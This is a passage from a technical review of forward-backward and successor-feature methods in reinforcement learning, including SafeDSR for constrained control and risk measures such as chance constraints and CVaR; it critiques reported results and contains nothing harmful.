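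Random policies help only when the program can identify the good ones. For visiting states evenly, the estimates from Soft FB's own networks had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the true scores, so they were almost useless for choosing a policy. Soft FB still scored 0.49 to FB's 0.37, probably because its candidates were better on average. The generative model raised Soft FB's correlation to 1.00 and its score to 0.90. For FB, it raised the correlation to 0.53 but left the score at 0.37, because FB's family contained no better policy.

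### What the constraint result means for safety

The constrained task rewards time near a goal but requires the share of time there to stay below 90 per cent. A deterministic policy either goes to the goal in every run, which breaks the limit, or in none, which earns nothing. This explains FB's score of 0.00. A policy that picks the goal in 89 per cent of runs satisfies the limit and earns nearly the full reward.

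Soft FB's average score of 0.65 has a 95 per cent interval of ±0.52, or 0.13 to 1.17, which extends beyond the highest possible score. The paper doesn't report individual scores for the three training runs, but two scores of about 0.98 and one of 0 would produce this average and, by a common formula, this interval. If those were the scores, the method worked almost perfectly in two runs and failed completely in the third, rather than partly meeting the constraint in all three.

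A user deploys one trained system, which may behave differently from the average over seeds. Three runs are also too few to establish how often training fails. If one of three failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 91 per cent. A user would therefore have to test each trained system, and each chosen vector, against the limit.

The score also does not show how a system failed. A system that never goes near the goal is safe but earns nothing, while one that goes there too often breaks the limit. Bagatella and colleagues do not state how they score a breach, so a zero could mean either failure.

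The search itself makes breaches likely. It looks for the highest estimated reward below the limit, and because the reward and the limited quantity are the same here, the selected policy's estimate tends to be just under 0.9. Each estimate uses 1,024 samples, which alone gives a typical error of about 0.01 near the limit. A policy that is actually near the goal 90.5 per cent of the time can therefore be estimated at 89.5 per cent and selected. Such an error could cause a failure even though the estimates rank the candidates well overall, with a correlation of 0.96. As with the energy limit on HalfCheetah, searching with a stricter limit, such as 0.87, would leave room for these errors.

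A policy that satisfies the constraint does so only on average. Because the agent never moves after its first action, a policy at 0.89 spends the whole run near the goal in 89 runs out of 100. If the region were hazardous, a limit on the occupancy measure would still allow those 89 runs.

### Results on simulated bodies

Bagatella and colleagues then tested general utilities on a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a maze, with five seeds each. The table shows results for two of these four environments, all using the generative model. The expert is a trained walking policy with noise added to its actions. Matching scores are the negative KL divergence, so higher is better in every row.

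| Objective | Walker, FB | Walker, Soft FB | Quadruped, FB | Quadruped, Soft FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even visits to states | 12.6 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Even visits to state-action pairs | 9.9 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Matching the expert's states | −5.4 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −4.6 |
| Matching the expert's states and actions | −9.4 | −1.5 | −9.9 | −0.8 |
| Speed under a constraint | 0.23 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.19 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |

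Soft FB's gains are large only when the objective includes actions. A stochastic policy has an obvious advantage there, since a deterministic one uses a single action in each state. When the objective depends only on the visited states, the gains are modest, and on the walker the two methods match the expert's states about equally well.

Soft FB shows no clear gain on the constrained task for any of the four bodies. The task rewards forward speed but requires the agent to move backwards for more than zero per cent of the time. A deterministic policy can satisfy this with one brief step back, so the task barely tests what Soft FB adds. It is also a weak test of safety, because the required behaviour is harmless and almost any policy that wobbles will meet the requirement.

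Bagatella and colleagues also scored FB vectors picked at random. On the walker, a random vector's policy visited states slightly more evenly than the policy FB's search selected (13.0 against 12.6). Soft FB's search always beat the random pick, but in a few cases not by a significant margin. The researchers attribute this to imperfect occupancy estimates and to a family of policies that may be too narrow in practice.

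### Correcting the vector after training

Even for ordinary rewards, the vector from FB's formula is often not the best available. Several methods improve it without changing the network's weights, and most need new interaction with the environment.

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) propose two such methods in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. One of them, LoLA, samples several vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, and moves the current vector towards those that produced more reward. In 20 episodes it raised returns by about 10 per cent on standard simulated bodies and 40 per cent on Meta Motivo's humanoid. Part of Meta Motivo's shortfall on reward tasks therefore arises because the formula gives the wrong vector, not because the model lacks the skills.

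LoLA has to reset the body to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but impractical on a robot. The second method, ReLA, does not need these resets. It trains a small network on new experience to predict the part of the return that the model's features miss, then follows the gradient. In a maze task, ReLA's performance dropped at first. Retraining all the policy's weights did much worse on the humanoid, where performance collapsed within a few steps and did not quickly recover. Changing only the vector thus protects skills the model already has.

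*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the user cannot write the reward down and the agent learns it only by acting. Its method, OpTI-BFM, estimates the reward's weights on the model's features and keeps a region of other weights that fit the rewards seen so far. At each step it tests 128 vectors and follows the one with the highest return under any weights in that region. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the vector that the formula computes from 50,000 labelled states.

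Rupf and colleagues also prove that the total return lost while learning grows no faster than d√n over n episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes exact successor features, a reward that the features can express, a perfect search at each step, and a vector that changes only between episodes. The bound does not limit harm, because an optimistic agent tries whatever might earn a high reward and may have to enter a bad state to learn that it is bad.

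*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* by Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) presents ZOL, a method that needs no new interaction. It uses the same ratio from F and B that Soft FB uses to resample stored states. ZOL multiplies each stored reward by its ratio and averages the results to estimate the policy's return, then adjusts the vector by gradient ascent to raise that estimate. One penalty discourages policies whose visits differ greatly from the data, and another keeps the vector near its starting point.

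Over 16 tasks, the average return rose from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6 per cent. LoLA reached 616.9 using new interaction. On eight maze and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose only from 45 to 47 per cent, and it fell in both large mazes. More gradient steps made the results slightly worse, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the ratios.

ZOL also cannot detect what a policy does outside the data, because it rescales its ratios much as policy compression rescales the weights of recorded runs. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can do little for tasks that require behaviour absent from the data.

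*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) searches for many good vectors instead of one. It divides possible behaviours into a grid of 2,500 cells, for instance by how often each foot touches the ground, and keeps the best vector found for each cell. A robot with a damaged leg could then switch to a stored gait that spares that leg. Each search takes 200,000 new episodes, so the method is realistic only in simulation.

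The results suggest that blending policy vectors can produce useful new behaviours, and that FB training produces behaviours before it learns which vector suits which reward. Blending two vectors helped especially on the harder tasks, while blending two sets of network weights brought no consistent benefit. The search reached nearly its full performance after only 40,000 steps of FB training, long before the vectors chosen by the formula stopped improving.

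All these searches can only find behaviors that the frozen network can already produce, a limit Bendib and colleagues note for their own search. Using different vectors in sequence loosens this limit somewhat. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) uses generative occupancy models to predict where each of many policies would lead over different lengths of time, then plans a sequence of policies. These sequences consistently did better than any single policy, with the largest gains on long tasks. This approach could meet a request such as "sprint first, then save energy", but it is not zero-shot by Di Ventura and colleagues' definition because it requires planning.

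## SafeDSR: changing safety costs separately from rewards

A robot's task often stays the same while the hazards around it change, as when someone leaves a stack of pallets between a warehouse robot and the shelf it has to reach. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) propose the Safe Deep Successor Representation (SafeDSR) for such cases. SafeDSR learns once where the agent will go, and keeps separate weights for what is rewarding there and what is dangerous.

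### Costs, budgets and prices

A constrained MDP adds to the reward one or more cost functions C(s,a), each with a budget b. The aim is to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b.

The total reward and total safety cost are both weighted sums of the occupancy measure's entries. The safety budget therefore adds one linear constraint to the polytope of possible measures, and the problem remains a linear program.

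Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, like the multiplier in the HalfCheetah search, so the agent maximises R − λC as an ordinary reward. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly to the current λ, while λ rises more slowly until the policy meets the limit.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route of 20 steps, 10 of them through a hazard, or by a safe detour of 40 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step gives a reward of −0.01, and each step in the hazard has a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the short route has a total reward of 0.80 and a total cost of 10, while the detour has a total reward of 0.60 and no cost. The short route scores higher when the cost weight λ is below 0.02, and the detour does when it is above.

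With a budget of 5, the best policy takes each route half the time, for a reward of 0.70. No penalty weight λ makes this policy the only optimum. At λ = 0.02, every mixture of the routes scores the same, including always going through the hazard. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places. The right weight gives the correct optimal value, a property called zero duality gap, but it may not identify the optimal policy. They keep updating the weight while the agent runs, so that the agent alternates between policies and meets the limit over time.

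The two routes show that the zero duality gap doesn't guarantee that Lagrangian training converges to the optimal policy, although Girstl and colleagues cite it as a guarantee.

### One prediction, two sets of weights

SafeDSR's first network turns each state-action pair into 128 features φ(s,a). Two lists of weights then predict the immediate reward, φ·w_r, and the immediate cost, φ·w_c. A second network learns the successor features M(s,a), so the expected future reward and cost are

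Q(s,a) = M(s,a)·w_r and K(s,a) = M(s,a)·w_c.

In the route example, three features would be enough: steps in the hazard, total steps, and arrivals at the goal. The short route has successor features (10, 20, 1), the reward weights are w_r = (0, −0.01, 1), and the cost weights are w_c = (1, 0, 0). If the hazard becomes twice as harmful, w_c changes to (2, 0, 0) and the predicted cost doubles, while M stays the same.

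Training uses recorded transitions for two kinds of update. One fits the features φ and the weights to the observed rewards and costs. It also trains another network to reconstruct the state and action from φ, so that φ keeps information about places that currently have neither reward nor cost. Training freezes the features after 50,000 steps but continues to update the weights.

The other update moves M(s,a) towards φ(s,a) + γM(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent would now choose in the next state s′. M therefore describes the current policy under the current weight on safety costs.

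The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q − λK, and for most of training it acts at random a quarter of the time. After each episode, the program updates λ as in the HalfCheetah search, using the difference between the episode's cost and the budget. This update counts all costs in an episode equally, whereas K discounts later ones. With γ = 0.99, a cost 200 steps ahead has 13 per cent of its weight when the agent chooses an action.

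The main baseline, SafeDQN, uses one network to predict the future total of R − λC. Whenever λ or the costs change, the whole network has to relearn its predictions.

*How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) had used the name SafeDQN for a different method, with separate networks for reward and risk. The reward network predicts future reward if the agent later acts to maximise reward, and the risk network predicts future risk if it later acts to minimise risk. Before the fork in the route example, the two networks would predict the short route's reward of 0.80 and the detour's cost of 0, a combination that no policy achieves. SafeDSR avoids this mismatch because both of its predictions use the same M.

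### Results with fixed hazards

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simulated maze of one, two or three rooms. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and its step length varies slightly at random. The rewards and costs are the same as in the route example, and the budget is 5. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

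The main metric is the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal without exceeding the budget of five steps in the hazard. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

| Rooms | SafeDSR | SafeDQN | Best of 11 other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,792 | 8,164 | 6,899 |
| Two | 2,138 | 98 | 9 |
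| Three | 682 | 0 | 0 |

By the end of training, SafeDSR reached the goal safely in about 70 per cent of episodes with one room, over 60 per cent with two and over 30 per cent with three. This metric is stricter than the budget constraint. In the earlier example, a robot that takes each route half the time meets its budget exactly, but half of its episodes are unsafe.

SafeDSR clearly outperforms the other algorithms in the larger mazes, but it is unclear why. Girstl and colleagues attribute its advantage over SafeDQN mainly to the successor features. However, according to their listed settings, SafeDSR makes ten updates for every ten steps in the environment, while SafeDQN apparently makes only one update in the same ten steps and uses batches half the size. SafeDQN also did much better in two rooms when it trained for longer. The other 11 algorithms ran with default settings, and many got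 stuck in corners or behind walls, so poor exploration probably explains much of their failure.

### Changing the hazard after training

Girstl and colleagues did change the costs after training. They trained SafeDSR with a diamond-shaped hazard, then replaced it with a large square or with an inverted diamond, where most of the safe area became dangerous and the old hazard became safe. They adapted the model in three stages and tested it after each:

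1. Refit the reward and cost weights, leaving M and the price unchanged.
2. Adjust the price for 100,000 steps.
3. Retrain the whole model, including M, for another 100,000 steps.

With the square hazard, refitting the weights was enough to move the agent's paths towards the new safe area. The agent also found ways through the inverted diamond, but the later stages had mixed effects. Retraining everything tended to help models whose features had been pretrained on observations from all over the maze, but sometimes made the others worse. The old hazard had kept the agent out of the areas it now needed, so without pretraining, its features represented them poorly.

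These tests show that SafeDSR can adapt, but not how much time it saves. The results are mostly plots of the agent's paths, with no comparison to SafeDQN or a newly trained agent under the same change. Refitting the weights also requires examples of the new costs, and the agent may have to enter the hazard to collect them.

### Why a new score may not produce a safer policy

New cost weights can re-score the current policy immediately, but they do not reveal what a different policy would do.

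Suppose the robot has learned to take the detour, and the hazard then moves from the short route to the detour. The new weights correctly raise the detour's predicted cost to 10. This prediction is useful on its own because an operator could stop the robot before it exceeds the budget.

But under M, the robot also returns to the detour if it takes a step towards the short route. M therefore predicts 42 steps and a cost of 10 after that step, compared with 40 steps and the same cost for going straight to the detour. The robot chooses the detour, although the short route now has a reward of 0.80 and no cost. Changing λ does not alter this choice, because the predicted costs are equal. The robot has to relearn M, and may need several rounds before the predictions at the fork reflect the short route's advantage.

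Re-scoring worked better in the maze with the square hazard, probably because avoiding a hazard in an open room often takes only small changes of direction. As in one-step FB, the agent gets one round of policy improvement. With exact successor features, the new behaviour scores at least as high as the old one on R − λC, but it may still exceed the budget.

An agent that already has successor features for several policies can switch between them. If the robot had also learned the short route, it could immediately find the better policy by re-scoring both. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapt Barreto and colleagues' method of combining a library of policies so that it handles tasks with constraints. In each state, their agent chooses the action with the best sum of reward and weighted safety under any policy in the library.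 It estimates a new safety weight for each task from the library's predicted returns. In a four-room maze, this led to fewer failures than ignoring the safety cost or fixing its weight at 1.

Feng and colleagues also bound how far their agent falls short of the best policy. The bound grows with the error in the estimated weight on safety costs and with the difference between the new task and the old ones. It applies to the reward and the weighted safety costs combined, so the agent can meet the bound and still exceed the safety limit if its reward is high enough. The weight estimate also assumes that some mixture of the library's policies is safe enough.

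A forward-backward representation offers a continuous family of policies instead of a library. The user can select a different policy without retraining by subtracting a new cost from the policy vector, as Touati and Ollivier do with forbidden states. The model's features and training limit how well this works, and the user still has to find a suitable λ.

### Average cost and rare harm

Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only the average cost per episode. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode has the same average as a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and no cost in the rest.

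| Measure | Cost of 1 every time | Cost of 100 once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost above 5 | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

Both policies stay within a cost budget of 1 and receive the same penalty for any cost weight λ. Treating them equally may be reasonable if the cost is a minor scrape, but not if a cost of 100 means a serious injury.

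SafeDSR's three-room results show how an interquartile mean can hide runs with high safety costs. At the end of training, the interquartile mean of the cost was 5.8, just over the budget, but the ordinary mean was 26.0, with a standard deviation of 63.5. One run with a cost of about 200 among ten would roughly produce these figures. The interquartile mean discards such a run, although the constraint is defined by the ordinary mean.

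*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent receives one unit each of reward and damage every time it goes left, until it goes right. If the average damage may be at most 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About a third of its episodes have more than 5 units of damage, and 2.6 per cent have at least 20. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times, so it has to count its left moves.

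*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) studies two limits between these extremes. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a given level. It ignores how far the cost goes past that level, so an allowed 1 per cent chance of reaching 5 could mean a cost of 6 or 6,000. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes the size of these costs into account, because CVaR is the average cost of the worst cases, as in the last two rows of the table.

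Under both limits, how the agent should act depends on how much cost it has already incurred. With a limit of 5, an agent that has incurred 4 should take less risk than one in the same place that has incurred none. Chow and colleagues therefore add the running cost to the state. *Saute RL* (2022) also extends the state, to enforce a limit that must hold with probability 1.

This extension conflicts with the separation that makes SafeDSR flexible. Once the running cost is part of the state, changing the cost function changes how the state evolves, so the agent has to relearn its successor features as well as its cost weights.

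*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an ordinary budget can enforce a chance constraint if the cost is suitable, although the two are not equivalent. For instance, if each step in a hazard costs 1, an average undiscounted cost of at most 0.01 ensures that the agent enters the hazard in at most 1 per cent of episodes. But this budget also rules out a policy that spends ten steps there in only 0.5 per cent of episodes, because its average cost is 0.05.

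The mean occupancy measure cannot provide the missing information, as the coin-tossing agent in the two-state example showed. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze, where a policy goes left in a third of episodes, right in half and back in the rest. If a new hazard on the left adds a cost of 30 per episode, the mean occupancy measure gives only the average cost of 10. Wiltzer and colleagues instead learn a distribution over the occupancy measures of single episodes, which shows that a third of episodes cost 30.

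In a windy grid, their method correctly ranked two policies under rewards it had not seen in training, both by average return and by the average of the worst 40 per cent of returns. For one reward, the policy with the better overall average had the worse average over that 40 per cent. The method can therefore re-evaluate a policy's risk when costs change, without adding the running cost to the state. It does not find safer policies, so a user would still need a family of policies to choose from.
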